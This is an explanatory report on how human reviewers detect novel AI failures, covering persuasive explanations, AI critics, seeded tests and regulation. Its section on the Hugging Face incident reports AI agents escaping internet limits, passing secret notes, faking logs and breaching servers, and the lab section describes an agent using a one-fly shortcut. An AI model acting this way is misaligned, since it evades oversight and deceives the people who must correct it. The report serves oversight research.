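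Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a later, more negative account of the research. The 2025 abstract reported that people did better with either kind of AI help than alone. In the later account, recommendations without rationales improved decisions compared with no AI, but recommendations with rationales did not. Evaluators who read rationales rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced, and they overruled the AI less often when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to people reading the persuasive text instead of checking for themselves.

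Experience may not protect people from this. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier paper by much of the same group, Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) found that AI rationales influenced subjective judgments at every level of expertise. Lane and colleagues also saw signs that rationales led people to reject promising but unconventional proposals. Unusual proposals are different from novel AI failures, but in both cases reviewers have less relevant experience to weigh against a fluent argument.

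Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge, from a short table of facts, whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time, and learned the correct answer after each case. One group got no explanation of the prediction, and the others read one that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

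None of the explanations changed accuracy significantly, but they led people to follow the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. In signal detection terms, people required more evidence before rejecting a prediction, so they caught fewer of the wrong ones. In an exploratory analysis, the more persuasive explanations also seemed to make people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, which would be a loss of sensitivity. The explanations gave no advantage even with feedback after every case.

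Other work suggests that misleading AI help may do more harm than correct AI help does good. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses reviewed intensive-care cases with and without an AI early-warning tool. The tool slightly improved their performance in some situations and made it much worse in others. In a 2026 conference talk, Ortmann Lee presented an experiment on Duolingo's English test in which human review amplified false signals from an AI, but a redesigned interface helped reviewers judge independently again.

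Explanations might train reviewers even if they don't help with the case under review. Gajos and Mamykina found in 2022 that AI recommendations with explanations did not improve people's own decision-making, even when the explanations contained facts worth learning. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), which cites that result, proposes explanations that address the mistake a person is likely to make. These would help a reviewer only with mistakes that somebody has anticipated.

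### AI critics

An AI critic looks for faults in an output instead of giving reasons to accept it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to comment on code written by ChatGPT. To create training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one as if they had found it during review. They then ranked several critiques of the same code, and OpenAI trained the critic to write the kind they preferred.

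CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each piece of code. Ordinary ChatGPT also caught more bugs than the contractors. McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the gap to three causes. The most important was that the contractors made fewer comments. The other two were that the contractors lacked some relevant knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and that some of the bugs were difficult.

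Making more comments is partly a matter of criterion, and the critic's criterion is adjustable. The system generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

quality score + length setting × number of passages criticised

A higher length setting favours critiques that comment on more passages. Longer critiques include more real bugs, but also more invented bugs and trivial complaints. The number of bugs caught is therefore not enough to show that a critic is better than a person at telling good code from bad.

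Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones, so the pair was better than the critic at telling real bugs from false ones. They also wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors without help. But they may have left some of the critic's invented bugs in those reviews, so it's unclear from that comparison whether the critic made the contractors themselves better at telling real bugs from false ones.

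McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless, and it found hundreds of errors the raters had missed. Most of these tasks did not involve code, although the critic had trained almost entirely on code. This is the best evidence in these trials that an aid can find failures outside the set used to build it. But the number of errors found doesn't show how many the critic missed or how often it objected to a sound answer. The tests with known bugs can't provide this information, because a person had either inserted or already caught every bug in them.

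An AI critic can help the doctor detect a failure that is novel to her if the critic recognises it. But language models have weaknesses too. Fox and colleagues' AI judges had difficulty with omissions, and a critic built on the same model as the drafting system may share its errors. CriticGPT is two years old and current models are much more capable, so its exact performance matters less now than how people worked with it.

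When contractors started from a critique written by CriticGPT, they often kept or deleted its comments but less often added their own. If the doctor works in the same way, she will filter the critic's objections well but add few of her own, and a failure that the critic overlooks will probably reach the patient. Failed highlighting did similar harm in Bowden and colleagues' air-traffic experiment. As a safeguard, the clinic could have the doctor write down her own concerns before she sees the critic's. She might still defer to the critic, as some people in Agudo and colleagues' courtroom experiment did to the AI, but the clinic would have a record of what she had noticed.

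## Observation of deployed systems: who noticed new failures, and when

In deployed systems, unlike in the planted-error experiments, nobody knows in advance which outputs are failures, and a failure is recorded only if someone notices it. Studies of deployed systems can therefore show who noticed a failure and how long that took (the detection delay), but not the detection rate. Most of the people described below used or tested AI systems themselves, so this evidence requires less inference from other tasks than the visual-search and cockpit experiments do. But the evidence is weaker in other ways because nobody controlled what these people saw or knew.

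### One assistant and 22 silent failures

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes failures in a personal assistant that Wu designed, runs and uses. The assistant carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a nightly summary of its notes, and sends Wu the results by WhatsApp or Discord. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 "silent" failures, in which something was wrong but every automatic check passed. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks at the time.

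One of these failures closely resembles the invented appointment. A language model writing the evening digest received a list of research papers relevant to Wu's project, inferred that the software had been released, and announced a release that had never happened. In another case, error messages leaked into the material for a nightly summary, and the model interpreted them as signs of a crisis at a well-known AI platform and wrote a confident analysis of it, though no such crisis existed.

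According to Wu, a person reading the output like an ordinary user found about 70% of the failures. The remarks that led to these findings were often vague, such as "this digest looks shallow", or about a message that had not arrived. Wu now sets aside 30 minutes a week to read the output without doing any programming.

The 70% is a share of the failures that somebody found, so it doesn't measure how many the reader missed. It also favours the reader because failures that the tests caught at once never became silent and so were left off the list, as Wu acknowledges. The reader was sometimes slow to notice a failure, as with a weekly review that consisted of leftover headings but looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

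A later paper on the same system suggests that the user noticed many of these failures without seeing an error in any text. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) sorted 24 incidents, including the original 22, by whether they had left the user any text that could reveal the failure. Sixteen had not, so at most eight of the original 22 had. Since the user discovered about 15 of the 22 (70%), the user must have noticed at least seven from something else, such as a missing message. Someone who expects a digest every evening can notice its absence without knowing anything about the fault. In Barto and colleagues' terms, this is surprise, and it doesn't require any memory of a similar failure. A doctor whose drafts each answer a different patient has fewer such expectations to rely on.

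### Checks built from past failures

Wu also checked whether the assistant's automatic audit, as it stood before each of the first 15 incidents, could have caught that incident. It could not have caught any of them, although it would have given a partial warning in two cases. With the checks Wu added after each incident, the audit would at least partly block the same kind of failure in 13 of the 15 cases (87%).

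The audit caught none of the 15 failures in time, partly because of how Wu chose them. A failure had to get past the automatic checks to count as silent, so any that the audit had caught in time would have been excluded. Wu's explanation of the misses is more informative. In 12 cases, the audit had no check of the relevant kind, so running the existing checks more carefully would not have helped. Error lists for reviewers can also omit the relevant kind of failure, and following such a list more carefully would not help either.

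Wu then tried to automate the reader's work with a two-layer observer. Five fixed rules, each derived from past incidents, scan the assistant's output for problems such as error codes in a digest or the same filler sentence repeated three times. If a rule fires, a language model examines the text and must quote the words that support its verdict. In tests of the rules alone, they caught all six known failures and flagged none of four sound outputs. They missed all four held-out failures of types that no rule covered, such as a false report that a conference had accepted a paper.

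Four cases are very few, since a detector that caught half of all new failures would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The result is unsurprising, though, because Wu chose held-out failures that no rule covered. The language model might have recognised some of them, but in normal operation it receives a text only after a rule has fired. The result is therefore good evidence about rules made from past failures, but hardly any evidence about whether a language model can recognise new failures.

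The observer raised no alarms in its first 12 days of live use. Wu had committed in advance to reporting such a period as an absence of evidence, and so gives no accuracy figure. On August 18, Wu noticed two faults in a nightly summary that none of the five rules could have caught. The model had invented a reliability label for one source and presented a social-media post as industry practice. Wu wrote a sixth rule the same day so that the software could look for repeats. Wu recommends this division of labour, in which a person finds new failures and software checks for their recurrence.

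People can also see a failure and mistake it for correct behaviour. The nightly summary was drawing nearly all its citations from a single month, because the software read only one end of an archive. Wu's repair passed 22 tests but only moved the problem to the other end. When the citations then all came from August, Wu and Claude, the AI system that helps to maintain the assistant, at first thought the new design was working as intended. Wu recognised the failure only after looking at the summary again. Some programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had similarly produced evidence of a defect without recognising it.

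The observer's own reports also needed review. Wu lists ten silent failures by the observer up to August, including a report that a healthy document was "truncated" when the observer had read only the first 2,000 characters. The observer also twice reported that a working part of the system was failing, and Wu found both errors by reading its reports sceptically.

All of this evidence comes from one system and one author, Wu, who built the assistant, used it, judged its failures and wrote the papers. Claude helped to write the incident reports, label them and draft both papers, and no independent person checked the labels. Wu has published the incident reports and the code, so others can check the counts and rerun the tests, but whether an old audit could have caught a failure remains a matter of judgment. The 70% is at most what Wu describes it as, a sign that a user can outperform a mature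 set of automatic checks, and Wu warns that this operator may be unusually attentive.

### Users who gave no sign of a problem

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied far more people in much less detail. They took 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from a public collection dating from 2023 and 2024. Three AI models tagged each conversation with up to 63 signals, such as "factual error" or "user expresses frustration". Claude Opus 4.6 then judged from a short report of these signals whether the conversation contained a failure and whether the user had reacted to it.

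The labels showed a failure in 62,557 conversations. In 79% of these, the user gave no sign of a problem. In 12%, the user reacted, for example by correcting the model, and in 9%, the user reacted to some problems but not others.

Some users may have noticed an error without giving any sign of it. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message, so anyone who spotted the error and left would count as having given no sign. Among longer conversations, the share without any sign was lower but still high, at 50%. Neither the overall share nor this lower one is a miss rate, but they do show that a company that waits for complaints will learn of only some of its system's failures.

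The labels are open to question. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the decisions about failure when they worked from the signal reports and on 86% when they read the conversations directly, so Potts and Sudhof chose the reports. But two labellers who read the same summary will tend to agree even if the summary is wrong. The models had to judge whether a conversation contained a factual error from the conversation itself, and their agreement on this, corrected for chance, was only 0.49, where 1 is perfect. Potts and Sudhof developed the categories by reading conversations themselves, but they don't report how accurate the labels are when compared with human verdicts.

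Four newer models answered 2,000 of the original one-message requests to test whether the results still held. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the old answers to under 10% for the new ones. Most of the remaining failures were again classified as failures the user gave no sign of. But no user saw the new answers, so this classification reflects the labeller's idea of which failures people would overlook.

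The fall in the failure rate is probably real, but it may be smaller than it looks. Potts and Sudhof point out that their labeller, Claude Opus 4.6, could detect failures reliably because it was much more capable than the models that produced the old conversations. It had no such advantage over the new models, which included Opus 4.6 itself, and any failure it couldn't recognise would have counted as a success.

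Even so, a system that fails less often can protect people who are no better at noticing errors. If users had not reacted to 79% of the old models' failures, about 33 of every 100 old answers would have contained a failure that drew no reaction. With the new models, at most ten of every 100 answers could, even if users reacted to no failures at all. Reviewers would find the remaining failures harder to catch, since people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

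The kinds of failure also changed. From the old answers to Claude Sonnet 4.6's, the number that wandered off topic fell from 74 to 0, while the number that gave more than the user had asked for rose from 344 to 558. A user who had learned to watch for wandering would have been watching for the wrong failure, much like the players in Bansal and colleagues' game after an update.

### Right answers reached the wrong way

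A reviewer who reads only the final output can't catch a failure that leaves the output looking right. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes such a case from a computational biology laboratory. Scientists there were testing whether AI agents could do ordinary laboratory work. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group.

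The agent's figures fell within the accepted range, and the team at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, but the same shortcut with another fly could have produced a badly wrong answer. The scientists didn't need to have seen this shortcut before to catch it, because they checked whether the agent had followed their rule about method ("compute per fly, then average").

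The lead researcher used another general check when agents had to label a fly's leg movements. He plotted the positions of the left and right legs over time. The two alternate when a fly walks, so if the plotted lines don't, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. He also described an error that this check misses. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that overlooks the difference can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs, and the legs still alternate on the plot.

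These scientists were better placed than most reviewers because they had set the tasks themselves, knew roughly what the results should be, and were studying failures on purpose. Passi and Singh report individual cases but no rates. They also show why few people would read an agent's steps in ordinary use. In a study they cite, a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them would take about half an hour. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how users who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying close attention to them.

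Readers also contribute to the problem when they mistake a well-written answer for a sound one. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots in three rounds. The last round's questions were about things that do not exist. One chatbot listed the changes introduced by an imaginary UNESCO charter on AI education, and another described the outcomes of a Brussels summit that never took place, citing respectable sources on the topics the summit would have covered.

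The evaluators often confused one quality with another, such as correctness with relevance or consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and judged wrong but well-formed answers credible. Oliveira and colleagues attribute these errors to the combination of plausible answers and readers' shortcuts. Their account fits the experiments on persuasive explanations, but it is based on only three evaluators, all members of the research team. The team also changed both the questions and the evaluation form in every round, so the effect of tiredness can't be separated from that of the new material.

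### Detection delay in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were not serving customers, but the case has an unusually detailed public timeline. The dates below that precede July 9 come from a letter to OpenAI, based on investigators' reports, from the office of US Representative Casar. Dates from July 9 onwards come from Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026).

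| Date | Event | Days since first breach |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents first get past the limits on their internet access | 0 |
| June 27 | OpenAI's security systems flag suspicious activity | 32 |
| July 5 | The systems flag suspicious activity again | 40 |
| July 9 | Agents enter Hugging Face's servers | 44 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 51 |
| July 21 | OpenAI says that its agents were responsible | 56 |

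The first alarm came 32 days after the first breach, and OpenAI's public acknowledgement came 56 days after it. Fortune also reports that the agents had begun leaving notes for one another more than two months before July 9. By that account, the first alarm came at least seven weeks after the notes began.

OpenAI's software detected something 12 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers, but the company let the tests continue after both alarms. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the cue was available and the system detected it, so the breakdown came in interpreting it or acting on it. Staff may have taken the alarms for harmless side effects of testing. Suspicious network activity is a familiar sign of trouble, but a large group of agents secretly working together was probably new to the people in charge. The dates can't show whether the tests continued because of that novelty.

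The agents also made themselves harder to catch. According to the letter, about 1,200 of them coordinated with one another, some faked records of their actions or tried to alter logs, and none alerted a human. An agent's own log may therefore give reviewers a false account. The letter comes from a critic who was pressing OpenAI for answers, so it focuses on the company's missed opportunities.

OpenAI disclosed further cases after the Hugging Face intrusion became public. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated its statement on July 28, a week after accepting responsibility. By then it had identified a small number of cases involving other public services, and it said that four accounts on four services were involved in the Hugging Face incident. The timing suggests that knowing about one case helped OpenAI find others, either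 because it prompted a wider search or because the same investigation led to them.

In Wu's case, the software that had been reading only one end of an archive also had a second fault of the same kind. It had been dropping four sources from the nightly summary, even though a note at the bottom included them in the count of sources analysed. Nobody looked for this fault during the first repair. Wu has since made it a rule to look for all others of the same kind whenever one fault turns up.

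### Failures missing from the record

These delays can be measured only for failures that somebody eventually found. On September 28, Wu discovered that two of the assistant's jobs had been saving notes without their contents for about five months. The assistant had been using these 327 empty notes in its summaries. Wu found them by accident, when a count for an unrelated question came out as zero instead of a positive number. The failure began around the end of April, well inside the period that the June paper covered. So at least one more silent failure was probably under way while Wu was analysing the 22 in the paper, but the paper could not include it because nobody had found it yet.

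Short studies tend to understate detection delay because the failures that take longest to find are the most likely to be still undetected when the study ends. Wu's June paper gives delays ranging from 13 hours to 60 days. The 60-day figure is for a faulty backup, and it includes several weeks that Wu spent looking for the cause after noticing the problem. The empty notes lasted more than twice those 60 days.

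The record is also skewed towards failures that are easy to notice. Anyone expecting a digest will notice if it's missing, but a slightly wrong claim in an otherwise good digest may never be noticed. A clinic that logged the errors its doctors caught would find many wrong doses and perhaps no invented appointments, and could easily conclude that its drafting system doesn't invent appointments.

Examining all the outputs, as Potts and Sudhof did with AI labellers, reduces the reliance on chance discoveries. It reveals failures that users never mentioned, but misses those that the labellers can't recognise. In August and September, Wu instead read the code of the assistant's own checks and asked what each would report if the thing it was checking had already failed. One check would have reported that a log was intact even if someone had deleted all of it. Another, meant to watch for software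 updates, had not run for four months. Readers of the assistant's messages could not have seen either fault, and Wu could find both without waiting for them to cause visible harm.

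## How to measure the miss rate for failures not yet seen

A clinic's log leaves out the failures that nobody noticed, so the most direct way to measure a miss rate is to plant known failures, or seeds, among the real outputs and count how many the reviewers miss. The seeds can't include failures that are new to everyone, but they can include types that are new to the reviewers. The reviewers' miss rate for those types is the closest measurable substitute for their miss rate on failures nobody has seen yet.

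### Threat image projection in airports

Airports have used seeds for more than 20 years. Threat image projection (TIP) software inserts a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Airports use TIP because real threats are so rare, and many countries require it (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 2022). Airports also use the results to identify officers who detect too few threats.

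According to Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, a screener who doesn't react to a projected threat within a set time gets a message telling her that she missed one. She also gets a message when she detects a projected threat or raises an alarm over a bag with no projected threat.

TIP trains screeners as well as testing them, because the extra threats and the feedback should make them better at finding threats. Its scores therefore measure how well screeners detect threats while TIP is in use. This matters little where TIP runs all year, because screeners would face a real bomb under the same conditions. But a clinic that seeded its drafts with errors for only one month a year would be testing its doctors when they were more alert than usual.

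*Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, a page by QinetiQ, which supports the system in the United Kingdom, lists familiarity with the appearance of threats among the benefits. This familiarity helps security, but it makes it harder to measure how screeners would cope with an unfamiliar threat. British screeners' detection of test images rose steadily until the images changed, so a TIP score probably reflects some memory of the image library.

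TIP scores need careful interpretation even for familiar threats. A University of Basel thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, describes the reliability and validity of TIP data as poorly researched and unconfirmed. The scores do seem usable when the images are hard enough and each screener has been shown about 100 of them.

### A seeded test for AI outputs

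Suppose a group of clinics employs 60 doctors, each of whom reviews 40 AI-drafted replies a day. About 2% of the drafts contain a failure. A test of how well the doctors detect novel failures could run as follows:

1. The testers choose eight types of failure that they believe the doctors have never met, such as invented appointments and test results from another patient's record. They write down what counts as each type.
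2. They divide the types at random into two sets of four. Half of the doctors receive training and guidance on one set, and the other half on the other set. Each type is then familiar to 30 doctors and novel to 30, so a difference in difficulty between types can't explain the result.
3. They plant two seeds among each doctor's next 1,000 drafts, one from the set she learned and one from the set they withheld, in random order. This takes 25 working days and raises the share of drafts with a failure from 2% to about 2.2%.
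4. They tell the doctors that the clinics sometimes run tests, but not when, how often or with what failures. Software intercepts any seeded draft that a doctor approves, so that no patient receives it.
5. They give no feedback on the seeds until every doctor has finished. They then ask each doctor whether she already knew about the type they had withheld, and leave out her result for that seed if she did.
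6. They report detection separately for familiar and withheld types, along with the false-alarm rate on sound drafts. A flag counts as a hit only if the doctor's reason for it matches the planted failure.

If every doctor's results counted, they might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Type of failure | Seeds | Flagged | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered in training | 60 | 48 | 12 | 20% | 12–32% |
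| Withheld | 60 | 12 | 48 | 80% | 68–88% |

Pooling the two rows would give a miss rate of 50% and hide the difference between them. The testers also need the false-alarm rate to calculate d′. The test measures the whole group because scoring one person seems to take 100 seeds in airports, and at two seeds per 1,000 drafts, one doctor would need about five years to see that many.

Researchers already withhold types of error when they test automatic detectors. Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025), in *Towards Automated Error Discovery*, built a system that recognises errors in chatbots' replies. They withheld between a quarter and three-quarters of the error types during training. In one test, the system's accuracy was 48% on known types and 22% on withheld types. In another, with different data, it was 46% on known types and 68% on withheld types. The withheld types in the second test may have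 been easier to recognise, so the clinics' testers should swap the types between groups of doctors.

Petrak and colleagues measured whether the system could sort bad replies by type, which is a different skill from telling bad replies from good ones. The planted-error experiments with doctors and programmers tested people but did not withhold error types in this way, so they cannot supply real figures to replace the invented ones above.

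### Three ways seeds distort the result

Seeds make failures more common, which tends to make reviewers flag more readily. If the testers planted 100 seeds among each doctor's 1,000 drafts, about 11% of the drafts she read would contain a failure instead of 2%, and she would probably catch a larger share of them than on an ordinary day. The experiments with catch trials suggest that extra seeds mainly help people find more failures of the same type. Heavy seeding with familiar types could therefore make the gap between detection rates for familiar and novel failures look wider than it is. The testers could check by giving some doctors more familiar seeds than others and comparing how many seeds of the withheld types each group catches.

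Reviewers may also recognise a seed as artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that TIP images sometimes look unrealistic because of visual artefacts or an implausible scenario. In a 2018 abstract, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and colleagues state that a screener should not be able to detect a projected threat just by spotting traces of the projection. Seeding errors in text can also leave traces, such as an inserted sentence that is more formal than its neighbours or an altered dose that contradicts the next line.

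Testers can measure how much reviewers react to traces of editing by making harmless edits with the same method, such as inserting a true sentence about opening hours. If doctors flag 60% of seeded drafts, 25% of drafts with a harmless insertion and 5% of untouched sound drafts, some of the 60% is evidently a reaction to the editing. d′ is about 0.9 with 25% as the false-alarm rate, but 1.9 with 5%. Copying real failures from another clinic avoids editing, but somebody noticed those failures, so they are probably easier to see than the ones nobody has found.

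The third distortion is that a seed stops being novel once the reviewer knows about it. Telling a screener through TIP that she missed a knife doesn't harm the test, because she already knew to look for knives. But telling a doctor that she missed an invented appointment would teach her a type of failure the testers had withheld. A doctor who catches the seed also learns the type and may warn her colleagues, so the testers need to finish before the other reviewers hear about it.

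Once a clinic has tested its doctors with a type of failure, that type is no longer novel, so next year's test will need new types. If the testers hold back feedback, a doctor who misses the seeded appointment may go on approving real appointments with the same fault for weeks. The testers would have to end the test early if a real case turned up.

### What a number of seeds can show

Suppose reviewers catch all 30 seeds in a test. If their true miss rate is m, the chance of this happening is

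(1 − m)³⁰

Reviewers with a miss rate of 10% have about a 4% chance of catching all 30 seeds. The chance is 5% at a miss rate of 9.5%, so by the usual 95% standard, a perfect score on 30 seeds doesn't rule out a miss rate of nearly 10%. When reviewers catch every seed, the upper limit on the miss rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of seeds.

| Seeds, none missed | Highest miss rate still plausible |
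|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The formula holds only if the seeds are separate, equally difficult trials. Thirty invented appointments in one doctor's messages would not meet that condition, because after catching the first she would look out for the rest. Testing a novel type of failure with 30 seeds therefore requires 30 reviewers, with one seed each.

Planting more seeds of the same few types also reveals little about other types. Suppose testers plant 25 seeds of each of four types, and reviewers miss 10%, 20%, 30% and 80% of them. The overall miss rate is 35%. If an analyst treats the 100 seeds as alike, the 95% interval is fairly narrow, from 26% to 45%, but it applies only to those four types. The rates differ so much between types that a standard prediction interval for a fifth type runs from 0% to 100%.

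A simpler argument leads to a similar conclusion. If the four tested types and the fifth all came at random from one large pool, there would be a one-in-five chance that the fifth is the type reviewers miss most often. Even if reviewers reliably caught all four tested types, they could still be blind to up to 53% of the types in the pool, according to the formula above with four types in place of 30 seeds. With 20 types the limit falls to 14%, so testers with 100 seeds would learn more from five seeds of each of 20 types than from 25 of each of four.

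In practice, testers plant the types of failure they can think of rather than drawing types at random from a pool. A failure nobody has thought of may differ from these in a way that makes it hard to notice, and planting more failures doesn't correct for that.

### Failures that two reviewers both missed

Capture-recapture estimates how many real failures reviewers overlooked, without seeding any. Biologists developed it to count animals. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and count how many turn up in the next.

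Suppose two doctors separately review the same 1,000 drafts, and a third person confirms which of their flags are right. One doctor found 20 failures and the other found 15, with 10 on both lists. The doctor with 20 found two-thirds of her colleague's 15. If she also found two-thirds of all the failures, there must be 30:

total failures = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

The doctors found 25 different failures between them, which leaves about five that neither found. This estimate is rough because the lists are so short, and an approximate 95% interval for the total extends to about 36.

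The formula works only if the failures one doctor finds are no easier for her colleague to find than the rest. Suppose the drafts also contained 12 invented appointments that neither doctor would ever question. Neither list would change, so the estimate would still be 30, although the real total would be 42. The more successful doctor would seem to detect 67% of the failures, but the true figure would be 48%.

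Two doctors from the same clinic may well miss the same novel failures, so the estimate is likely to leave out many of the failures this method would be most useful for counting. Pairing a doctor with a different kind of checker, such as a pharmacist, may help, but only with failures that at least one of them can recognise.

The estimate can also be too high. If one doctor concentrates on doses and the other on tone, their lists will overlap less than chance would predict. With 5 failures in common instead of 10, the formula gives a total of 60.

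### The chance that the next failure is of a new type

Good-Turing estimation addresses a different question, which is how much of the variety in failures a log has yet to capture. Suppose a clinic has logged 40 failures of 12 types. Twenty were wrong doses, two types occurred four times each, three occurred twice, and six occurred once. The estimate is

chance that the next detected failure is of a new type = types seen once ÷ failures logged = 6 ÷ 40 = 15%

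If we removed one failure at random from the log and treated it as the next to arrive, it would look new in six cases out of 40, because the rest of the log would contain no failure of the same type.

The result depends on how the analyst defines a type. If she groups four of the six single cases into one type, only two types remain that occurred once, and the estimate falls to 5%. The estimate also holds only if future failures come from the same mix as past ones, so an update to the model could make it worthless.

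More importantly, the 15% is a share of detected failures only. If reviewers are worse at catching new types, new types will make up a larger share of the failures that occur than of those in the log. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of familiar types of failure and 20% of new types, as in the invented results above. For every 100 detected failures, the 15 of new types come from 75 that occurred (15 ÷ 0.20), and the other 85 come from about 106 (85 ÷ 0.80). New types then account for 75 of 181 failures, or about 41%.

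That correction applies the 20%, which comes from types that testers knew, to types that nobody has listed. If reviewers cannot detect some new types at all, those types add nothing to the log or the estimate, however common they are.

### Measures that cannot replace a detection rate

Most organisations already have figures on their reviewers, such as the approval rate, which is the share of outputs a reviewer passes. The doctor in the earlier worked example flagged 62 of 1,000 drafts, 20 of which contained a failure. The table compares her with two imaginary colleagues who also flagged 62.

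| Doctor | Failures caught | False alarms | Approval rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent colleague | 20 | 42 | 93.8% | 100% |
| Doctor in the worked example | 13 | 49 | 93.8% | 65% |
| Poor colleague | 1 | 61 | 93.8% | 5% |

The override rate, the share of outputs that a reviewer changes or rejects, has the same weakness. It also depends on how often the AI system fails. If an update halves the number of failures, a careful reviewer will override less often while being just as careful as before. A reviewer can also change a draft but leave the error in it, as some physicians seem to have done with AI-drafted replies.

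Review time can show that a reviewer isn't reading, for example when she approves a 300-word draft four seconds after opening it, which is too short a time to check it against a patient's record. But a long review doesn't mean that she noticed anything, as the cases of "looking but not seeing" showed. Her own confidence isn't a reliable sign either.

Reviewers who agree more can together miss more failures, so a manager who rewards agreement could favor the worse pair. Suppose two doctors review 1,000 drafts with 20 failures, raise no false alarms and catch 10 failures each. If they catch the same 10, they agree on every draft and together miss half of the failures. If each catches a different 10, they agree on 98% of drafts and together miss none.

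In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a perspective piece without new data, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn that an organisation can keep human oversight in name while losing the ability to scrutinise what its AI systems recommend. They suggest that people come to rely on a system through repeated satisfactory use, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct this. A rising approval rate could then mean that the system is improving or that its reviewers are checking less. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend having people justify high-stakes decisions in their own words, which would at least give an auditor written reasons to check against the facts.

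### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it, including for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The last term seems broad enough to include novel failures. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

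The article sets no detection rate. It requires providers to enable people to detect problems, "as appropriate and proportionate", but not to show how many problems those people detect. The only number it sets is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The article doesn't require any check that the two people have different blind spots.

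The European Commission's *Article 26* page explains that organisations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which would let them look for earlier cases of a failure they have just discovered. Neither article requires them to test their reviewers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* discusses how hard it would be to enforce the duty about awareness of automation bias, and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of that bias.

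None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the August 2, 2026 start of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of December 2, 2027 for those systems and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, including medical devices.

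### A safety case that relied on human oversight

AI developers sometimes rely on human reviewers in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued partly that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human employees from doing severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to do such harm. The model's test results suggested that it was not that stealthy.

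*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepMind had asserted this human baseline without demonstrating it. DeepMind promised "threat modelling and examples" as evidence in the safety case but offered only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy. It didn't specify who would review the model's work, what they could block or how quickly they could step in. DeepMind had acknowledged some of the weaknesses, such as the large volume of AI-written code that people might have to review.

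Barrett and colleagues cite, as counterexamples, disasters that happened under ordinary oversight without anyone being stealthy. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. These cases show that a single accepted change can do enormous damage, but they don't provide a miss rate, because nobody knows how many bad changes reviewers at such companies had stopped.

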